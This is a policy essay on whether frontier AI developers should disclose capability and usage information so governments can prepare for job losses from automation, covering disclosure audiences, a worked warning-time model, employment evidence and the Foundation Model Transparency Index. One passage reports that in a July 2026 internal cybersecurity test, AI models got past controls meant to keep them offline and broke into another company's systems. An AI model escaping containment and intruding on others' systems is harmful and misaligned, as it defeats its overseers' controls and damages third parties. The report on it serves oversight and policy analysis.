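# Disclosure rules for frontier AI developers as economic policy for mass automation

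## Who discloses what about frontier AI, and to whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, summarise documents and operate a computer. Some governments now require the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, to disclose facts about them, and the developers disclose other facts by choice. Most of this disclosure concerns possible disasters, such as cyberattacks or attacks with biological weapons. Some economists and policy researchers also want information from these companies to prepare for mass automation, the replacement of human labour by machines across many occupations within a few years.

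Few companies develop frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed examples of frontier models as of March 2025, which came from eight developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. Newer models have since replaced those, but the companies have changed much less. Cost helps keep the group small. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

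### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. The developer first collects and cleans data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months, and acquires general knowledge. In post-training, the developer adapts the model for use by training it further on selected material, rewarding good answers and testing it, and repeats these steps until the results are satisfactory. Engineers then combine the model with other software to make a product, as OpenAI did when it put its model GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updating.

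Outsiders usually learn very little about the early stages. Developers have a commercial reason for silence, since news of a pre-training run tells rivals what is coming long before it arrives, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Deployment has two parts, and the first, internal deployment, is harder to see. It is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the company ever releases the model. OpenAI employees, for example, can use an upcoming model through a staff version of ChatGPT. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define the term more narrowly, counting only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues reject that limit because it excludes models that customers also use, even when those models do the developer's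 most sensitive work.

OpenAI described its own version of the path on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model starts in a research stage, in isolated environments without internet access. Staff then use the model, which at this stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The last stage is release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and outside parties also test the most capable models before release.

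Outsiders normally learn something substantial about a model when it is released. The main document is the system card, which the developer publishes alongside the model to describe what it can do, how the company tested it and what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, is typical. It has chapters on training data, internal deployment, false statements and resistance to misuse, and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

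Sometimes the public hears earlier. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. OpenAI thus voluntarily gave the public at least sixteen days' notice about one capability before the date on the system card.

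The public also learns about frontier AI from accidents. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another company. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, and the public learned that the model existed because of the incident.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why outsiders learn less about models used inside a company than about released ones. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whatever the company itself discloses. Internal use produces none of these signals. Developers have begun to write about internal use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it. But readers get that section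 only at release, after the period it describes has ended.

External testing can also come late. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, asked whether external tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that the external tests for deception, cyberattack skills and awareness of being tested had all come before deployment, while another was that external testing had finished only afterwards.

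The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the usual stages of development, testing and operation, but notes that AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making these stages less distinct. Tests before deployment are a weak guide to what an agent will do in use.

### What developers know and what employers know

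Anyone trying to foresee job losses needs some facts that AI developers hold. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, how fast the models are improving, and how much of the improvement comes from AI research acceleration, the speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI to do AI research. They also hold usage data, which are aggregated records of the tasks people and firms give to an AI system, such as the share of last month's requests that asked for help with a spreadsheet.

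Employers know whom they dismissed after buying an AI system, whose jobs they redesigned, and which vacancies they decided not to fill. The unfilled vacancies are easy to miss because they do not appear in any list of layoffs.

If an insurer starts using AI to process claims, the developer can see that a large customer is sending it more and more claims documents, but not whether the insurer has cut its claims department, moved the staff to other work, or begun to settle claims faster. The insurer knows which of these happened, but does not know whether the next model, which the developer already uses internally, will be able to handle the disputed claims that the insurer's remaining staff now work on.

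Economic policy needs information from both developers and employers because either is misleading alone. A government with only the developers' information may overestimate job losses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better in tests before deployment than in practical work, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Even a model that can do a job may displace nobody for years if firms are slow to adopt it. Employers' information describes decisions already taken with models already on sale, so a government that relies on it alone may act too late, since a retraining programme or a change to unemployment insurance takes time to set up. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in measures that do not work and waiting for solid data risks leaving people unprotected.

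A frontier developer is also an employer, and its own programmers and researchers are among the first people whose work its best models can do. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. This is early but limited evidence about automation, because the figure measures code rather than jobs and doesn't show whether the company hired fewer engineers as a result.

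Researchers have mostly had safety in mind when choosing what developers should disclose. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions about internally deployed models, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Several of the answers would also interest a labour economist, including how long the models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), which tasks they do, and how far they exceed the models that the public can use. Charnock and colleagues made the last question one of their four priorities because it bears on risk, but a labour ministry would ask something similar to find out what employers will be able to buy next. Bommasani and colleagues expressly left the effects of AI on labour out of their report.

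### The audiences

Disclosure can be public, available to anyone, or confidential, given to a regulator, auditor or evaluator who may not publish it. The choice matters for job losses because many of those who would have to prepare for them are citizens, firms and local bodies with no right to see confidential disclosures.

The public in this sense includes a student choosing a course, a union preparing for wage talks, a college deciding what to teach and a town that depends on one large office. All of them could change their plans if they knew more. The public also includes the developer's competitors. The loss a company suffers when rivals learn from its disclosure is called the proprietary cost, and it is one reason public documents tend to stay general. For example, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme for company reports, OpenAI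 describes its risk assessment as a combination of methods across all stages of development, which is too general to help anyone plan a training budget.

Redaction is a middle course in which the company removes passages from a document before publishing it. For instance, a developer might state that its researchers hand more of their work to AI than they did three months ago but black out the percentage, so readers learn the direction of the change but not its size.

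A regulator can demand answers on a schedule, compare companies and, if the law allows, impose penalties, but what it can do about employment depends on its remit. An agency that receives reports about catastrophic risk may lack both the staff to draw conclusions about jobs and permission to pass the reports to a labour ministry. Reports also don't always include the evidence behind them. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for summaries of the risks of internal use, not the underlying test data. Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", in which a developer would write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected readers, including government agencies, so officials would learn about the system earlier but the public would not.

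Outside evaluators can check the accuracy of a developer's reports, which ordinary readers cannot do. Charnock and colleagues concede that it is hard to confirm a report's accuracy without access to the developer's internal models and systems. An evaluator with access may contribute to a risk report, which judges how likely a developer's models are to cause serious harm and gives the reasons. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report using internal documents and the company's answers to its questions.

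This kind of access usually depends on an agreement with the company being examined. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let four groups work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, resolving disputes and the timing of publication. The groups will assess the models' behaviour, the safeguards and the monitoring systems, but not effects on employment.

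Because investors are about to risk money, securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material information in a prospectus. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors can use the prospectus to decide on a price, and can sue if it misled them. They have good reason to ask how much customers will pay for automated work, but less reason to ask what happens to the people who used to do it, unless that threatens the company's income.

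A statistical agency is the least prominent of these audiences and possibly the best suited to employers' information. It can ask thousands of firms the same questions, keep each answer confidential and publish only the totals, so a firm can report cutting its claims department without telling its rivals. In principle, it could treat developers' usage data the same way. However, an agency learns only what it asks about. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, surveys employers every month to count jobs, but does not record in that count why a job disappeared.

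### Disclosure, testing and licensing

A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal information. A testing rule requires it to gather information by running certain tests or letting someone else run them. A licensing rule requires it to get permission before going ahead. One law can contain all three, but they limit a developer in different ways.

Drug regulation in the United States combines confidential disclosure, licensing and public disclosure. A company has to test a new drug in trials and, as Kwon and Casper note, must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed protocols and results before and during those trials. This disclosure is confidential. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, which works as a licence. The leaflet in the box is public disclosure.

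Under a pure disclosure rule, a frontier developer could release a model that alarmed its own staff, provided it reported the facts. A testing rule would require the developer to run tests, but the public might never see the results, and a bad result would block the release only if the rule provided for that. Only a licensing rule gives someone outside the company the power to refuse a release.

When a rule takes effect matters as much as its type. Neither a licence for release nor a duty to publish a system card at release would cover internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on internal models whenever their use of those models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days, so that disclosure does not depend on a product release.

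Developers also set conditions for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further safeguards bring that risk down. This resembles a licensing condition, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets it. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It does not cover job loss, so a model able to do the work of an entire payroll department could meet all its conditions.

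## The economists' statement of July 2026 and the economic argument for disclosure

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published an 88-word statement called "We Must Act Now". The official announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford), Ajay Agrawal (University of Toronto), Anton Korinek (University of Virginia, then on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham (METR). The signatories wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They thought this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now and build institutions that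 steer it towards complementing people.

Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included people who had served in government, such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Axios attributed the broad agreement to wording that the organisers had kept "tight and vague". Poets&Quants (2026), a news site about business schools, noted that the statement recommended no policies.

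The signatories did not ask AI developers to disclose anything, and an economist could sign the statement while opposing every reporting rule now in force. The case for disclosure combines the worries behind the statement with other researchers' claims about AI companies.

The announcement quotes Cunningham as saying "We are driving in the fog"; he found it extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next. (Lichtenberg credited the remark to Korinek.) Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Disclosure could help with both the uncertainty and the shortage of time if developers can see further ahead than everyone else.

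John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the statement for urging policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates who signed, defended steering, arguing that the industry's current aims amount to displacing people from meaningful work. One can support a disclosure rule without agreeing with Acemoglu, because it leaves the direction of the technology to the companies. It would also give policymakers some of the knowledge that Cochrane thinks they lack.

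### From the worries to a disclosure rule

The argument starts from the claim that automation may move faster than the institutions that help workers. In *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, a white paper from a March 2025 workshop in Washington, Lee, Soroushian and colleagues warned that purely reactive policy may fall short given the scale, complexity and pace of the changes. The speed of job losses matters more here than the total. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% of jobs a year. Over two years it would be 5% a year, a very different task for unemployment offices. Economists also disagree about whether the number of jobs will rise or fall. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists in June 2026, half expected no net change, five expected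 losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Preparation also takes time, because measures to help workers must first be designed, legislated for, funded and staffed. Lee and colleagues point out that the COVID-19 pandemic put US safety-net programmes under severe stress, and they want the government to modernise the technology behind these programmes before the next shock. In *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a brief for the US government, Manning (2025) proposed that the Labor Department explore a support programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation. It would draw on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which was meant to help workers whose jobs were affected by foreign trade. Manning also wanted officials, industry leaders and academics to agree in advance on how to measure disruption and what to do at each level of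 it.

Developers see new capabilities before anyone else. Stix and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research collected the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These anecdotes are several years old. They show that a lead of six months or more is possible, but they don't establish how long the usual lead is today.

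Finally, developers may have little reason to share what they see. Stix and colleagues give two incentives for keeping their best models internal. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, may earn a developer more by speeding up its own research than by serving customers. And in a race where the winner takes most of the market, secrecy keeps rivals from learning how far ahead the leader is. The result could be what they call undetected economic and power accumulation. If the progress came from better software, the developer would not need to buy much new hardware, so outsiders would miss one of the usual signs of progress. A company with a mostly artificial workforce could then enter other industries and undercut firms that depend on people. Workers there could lose their jobs even if their own employers had never bought an AI system.

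This last claim is less generally true than the others. A company that wants customers has reason to advertise what its models can do, and OpenAI told the public about Astra's cyberattack abilities before releasing it. The claim fits best when publicity would help rivals more than it would help sales, as with the abilities of a model the company does not plan to sell soon, or how quickly its research is speeding up.

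Supporters of disclosure conclude from these four claims that governments must require it. The researchers who made the claims are more cautious. Manning wrote that leading developers "should be encouraged" to publish anonymised data on how people and businesses use their models. Lee and colleagues favour partnerships through which companies would share data with government. Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to the companies, and suggested that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return for information. The case for a legal duty also depends on the claim that encouragement will not be enough. One can reasonably argue this, because a company that discloses alone gives up proprietary information while the benefit goes to everyone else. A rule that binds all developers makes each of them give up something and learn something, although a national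 rule would not bind foreign rivals.

### Warning time

Warning time is the period from when a government learns that a model can do a job to when employers start cutting large numbers of those jobs. With prompt disclosure, it includes the internal lead, which runs from the developer's discovery of the capability to the model's release, and the adoption lag, which runs from release to the first large cuts. Without disclosure, the government learns of the capability at release and has only the adoption lag.

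The numbers in this example are invented. In month 0, staff at a developer find that their new model can settle disputed insurance claims from start to finish. The company releases it in month 6. Insurers spend 18 months testing it, signing contracts and rewriting their procedures, and from month 24 they dismiss 1,000 claims handlers a month. The government needs 22 months to set up a support programme for these workers: 10 to pass a law, 4 to fund the programme and 8 to hire staff and open it.

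If the developer discloses the capability in month 0, support is ready in month 22, two months before the first dismissals. If the government starts work at release, support is ready in month 28, after 4,000 people have lost their jobs. If it waits until the losses show up in official statistics, say in month 30, support is ready in month 52, after 28,000 people have lost their jobs.

If L is the internal lead, A the adoption lag and P the preparation time, support comes in time with disclosure when P ≤ L + A, and without disclosure when P ≤ A. Disclosure therefore determines whether support comes in time only when A < P ≤ L + A. With a lead of 6 months and a preparation time of 22, the adoption lag must be at least 16 months but less than 22. If insurers take two years to adopt the model, preparation can start at its release and still finish in time. If they take one year, support comes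 too late even with immediate disclosure, although it still comes six months sooner than it would without disclosure.

Now suppose that the pace of AI progress doubles. Stix and colleagues show how this could happen in a hypothetical company. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. An AI system that helps with the research then raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. At the new rate, a threefold gain takes t years, where 9^t = 3, so t is one half and a year's progress takes six months. (METR studied the actual pace at Anthropic in 2026.)

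The legislature does not speed up, so the preparation time in the example stays at 22 months. The effect on warning time depends on how developers and employers react.

| Invented case | Internal lead | Adoption lag | Support with disclosure | Support without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 6 months | 18 months | 2 months early | 4 months late |
| Pace doubles, and developers release models in half the time | 3 months | 18 months | 1 month late | 4 months late |
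| Pace doubles, and employers also adopt in half the time | 3 months | 9 months | 10 months late | 13 months late |
| Pace doubles, employers adopt in half the time, but developers keep models inside as long as before | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months late | 13 months late |

Most of the damage comes from faster adoption, which disclosure does not prevent. Faster progress also makes the government's plans go out of date sooner. In the 22 months the government takes to prepare, AI now advances as far as it previously would have in 44, so a programme designed for claims handlers may open when models can also do underwriters' work.

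Shortening the preparation would help more than disclosure does. If the law and the budget already existed, only the 8 months of hiring and opening would remain. With a lead of 3 months and an adoption lag of 9, support would be ready 4 months early with disclosure and 1 month early without it. The programme would still need a trigger. Lee and colleagues discuss triggers that expand support automatically when economic data cross a threshold. A trigger based on job losses would fire only after the cuts had begun. With a 6-month delay in the statistics and 8 months of hiring and opening, support would come 14 months late. A trigger tied to what models can do, or to how heavily insurers use them, could fire before the first dismissal, and it would need information from developers.

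### Jobs and productivity so far

Nobody can check now whether automation will outpace institutions, but if it were already doing so, employment and productivity figures ought to show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The August 2026 revision follows one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how susceptible a job's tasks are to language models, and compares each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

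They found no widespread job displacement. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

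This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the change. Much of the existing safety net would also do little for people who never got a first job, since unemployment insurance in the United States depends on past earnings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks give reason for doubt. The first adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation, which reduces the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates more because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the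 adjustment removes part of the real effect.

The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later fall was a return to normal. But by November 2022 they had already returned to roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed occupations, and they then fell about 17 points below it. The most serious doubt is whether the ADP firms, which tend to be large, resemble the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could not be distinguished from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how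 the Census Bureau weights its survey.

Productivity figures give even less sign of mass automation, which would let firms produce much more per worker. In November, Furman, who signed the July statement, examined the AI boom's effect on the US economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy with and without the surge in data-centre spending. He estimated that the surge had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. In the simulations, the surge and the accompanying stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

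These estimates cover only the extra demand that AI has created and leave out productivity gains. Furman thinks AI is probably starting to raise productivity a little, but that the signs are "debatable and not large". A boom that lowers unemployment by 0.3 points could hide a modest loss of jobs to AI, and in Furman's model the boom's effects would roughly reverse if the spending and the stock market gains disappeared.

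Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged the effects on jobs so far to be small and mixed, and thought the recent rise in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and concluded that most of the transition is probably still to come.

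The claim that automation will outpace institutions is thus still a forecast. The evidence counts against the claim that this has already happened, but we can learn little from it about models that most firms have not adopted or have not seen. It does support Korinek's point about waiting, because a government that wanted proof from employment data before acting would still not have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap for young workers in August 2025, 33 months after the release of ChatGPT, and a year later they still could not say how much of it was due to AI.

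### Objections

One objection is that a model's capabilities are a poor guide to its effect on jobs. When work becomes cheaper, demand for it can rise, so a firm whose claims handlers become twice as productive might keep them all and sell more insurance. Technologies also spread slowly. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that factories built around one large engine, with belts running to every machine, had to be redesigned before they saw the benefits of electric power. Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most for the jobs usually called at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do in theory gave higher figures than measures of what people use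 it for.

This objection is right about test scores, since a government that paid for retraining every time a model passed an exam would waste a lot of money. It is weaker against disclosing how people use models, and two of the five measures that Slok compared come from records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Slow adoption also weakens the case for disclosure more directly. If employers take longer to adopt a model than governments take to prepare, nobody needs to know about it before release. One of the main disputes is therefore whether AI will spread as slowly as electric power did. An insurer can use a better model in its existing software without rebuilding its offices, but it has to trust the model with decisions that customers may challenge in court.

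Another objection is that statistical agencies could measure the effects of AI without help from developers. Much of Manning's brief explains how. The Census Bureau could ask tens of thousands of firms every two weeks whether they use AI and how it affects their hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could publish quarterly data on which occupations people leave and enter. Approved researchers could get secure remote access to confidential data, instead of going through months of paperwork as they do now. States can also question employers directly, as New York does with a checkbox on its layoff notices.

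Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's payroll records because they found that the main public surveys either do not collect the necessary details or are too small to follow young workers in occupations exposed to AI. They also used Anthropic's usage data, which, unlike an employment survey, separate requests that hand a task over to the model from requests in which a person works with it. Together, these data showed that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, with no similar decline where people mostly worked with the model.

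Still, ADP and Anthropic provided these data without a disclosure law, so the study supports access to company data and only indirectly supports mandatory disclosure. Better surveys might make that access less important for measuring effects that have already occurred. But they would not give more advance warning, since employers cannot report on models they have not seen.

A third difficulty is that information helps only if someone can act on it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure laws on subjects from company accounts to restaurant hygiene. Their central argument was that such laws work when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice the changed decisions and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets both conditions, because diners see it when choosing where to eat and the owner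 loses business if the grade is bad.

Even in that favourable case, the evidence is disputed. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell after Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and found no such effect once they took account of a salmonella outbreak in southern California. The difficulty of showing that restaurant grades prevent food poisoning is a reason not to assume that a technical report on an unreleased model will protect claims handlers.

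The reply is to design the disclosure around a decision that someone has to make. A union negotiating a three-year contract could use the news that a model now settles disputed insurance claims without supervision, and so could a college deciding how many students to admit to an insurance course. Neither could do much with a score on a programming test. A labour ministry is in a better position than either if it has a programme ready to expand and its officials have agreed in advance what would trigger the expansion, as Manning proposed. Without those, a ministry that learned about the claims model in month 0 would still have 22 months of work ahead.

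## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how much developers publish and why they withhold

The case for a disclosure rule is weaker if developers already publish what governments need. The most detailed check of whether they do is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on what they make public about their main AI model. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Editions of the index came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the economists' statement, sits on its advisory board.

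### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 facts, or indicators, that a company could disclose and awards a point for each one the company discloses in enough detail. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators cover its design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids them to do and how it handles misuse.

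In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, and had four weeks to write a report that addressed every indicator. The researchers used public documents to compile reports on six others they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent searched the same sources and found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators per company, which suggests that some public information is hard to find even for people who know where to look.

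Two researchers then scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed in 89% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies received their draft scores and had a week to send a first response, and many then emailed and met with the team. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

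A company can also earn a point without disclosing the information. The researchers generally award it if the company says that another firm holds the information and names that firm. They usually also award it if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract.

### The December 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, compared with 58 for the 14 companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

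| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

The three highest scorers are not frontier developers. IBM told the researchers that its model cost about $10 million to build, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs. The table includes seven of the eight frontier developers that the California report listed, all but Tencent, and these seven average only 32. (Stanford's AI institutes have partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the scores.)

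No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues that year. The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and every frontier developer has since replaced its flagship.

### How much of the fall is real

Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out, and they had averaged about 63, judging from the published scores. The four newcomers averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. But IBM and Writer rose sharply, while the other seven all fell, and their average dropped from 54 to 39.

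Six companies have taken part in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score was 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Every company's score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but this is not strong evidence of a trend because the researchers did not measure the same thing in the same way each year.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged from 2024. Another 36 were derived from old indicators, and 55 were new. Several indicators also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published as much as before could therefore lose points.

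The earlier rise has a similar weakness. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked the companies to write reports, which could include facts that nobody had published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these new facts added 14 points to the average score. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports, so they may have lost some of this benefit.

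Individual answers are better evidence that companies withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft as the provider of its computing power. Neither answered those questions in 2025. Meta had published a technical report on Llama 2, the model that the researchers scored in 2024, but published none for Llama 4. Meta wrote its own report for the index in both years, so a change of author cannot explain the fall in its score. Mistral's score fell partly because the company changed strategy, from a flagship model that anyone could download in 2024 to one available only as a service in 2025.

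Several large companies became more secretive, but the index cannot show by how much. For economic policy, the low level of disclosure and what the companies leave out matter more than the trend.

### What is missing for economic policy

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the whole industry as opaque about four subjects: training data, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society. The last two are the most directly relevant to jobs.

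Companies earned an average of 25% of the points on the five indicators about usage data. Anthropic, which publishes analyses of the tasks people give to Claude, earned three of the five points and OpenAI earned one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI earned none. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The company Writer still received full marks for usage data, presumably because the researchers accept a statement that a company's customers hold the information.

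Companies did little better on the seven indicators for impact, averaging 29%. These indicators include the split between consumers and businesses, the five businesses that use the model most, and the five largest government contracts. If a union learned that its members' employer was one of those five businesses, for example, it could raise the employer's use of the model in the next round of talks.

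None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition concerns effects on jobs, so a company could score 100 without revealing anything about whether its customers employ fewer people. The first two editions came closer, with an indicator on which sectors of the economy a model affected. None of the 14 companies earned that point in 2024, and none earned the points for usage reports or for statistics on where users live. For 2025 the researchers replaced most of the impact indicators with questions about a model's products and users, which companies can answer more easily.

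The index also covers only models that a company has released. The indicator closest to the internal lead covers plans for future models, features or products, and nine of the 13 companies earned that point. But a company can earn it by announcing new features for an existing product, which would give a labour ministry no warning of what an unreleased model can do.

Training compute figures are relevant to employment because they would help outsiders judge how quickly AI can keep improving. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, explains that if progress comes mainly from more compute, the time needed to build chip factories, data centres and power grids will limit its speed. If it comes mainly from better methods, it could go much faster. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training runs. Ritchie found that no developer had reported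 the figure for any of the leading models on a recent timeline, and that outside estimates, where they exist, can be wrong by a factor of 30.

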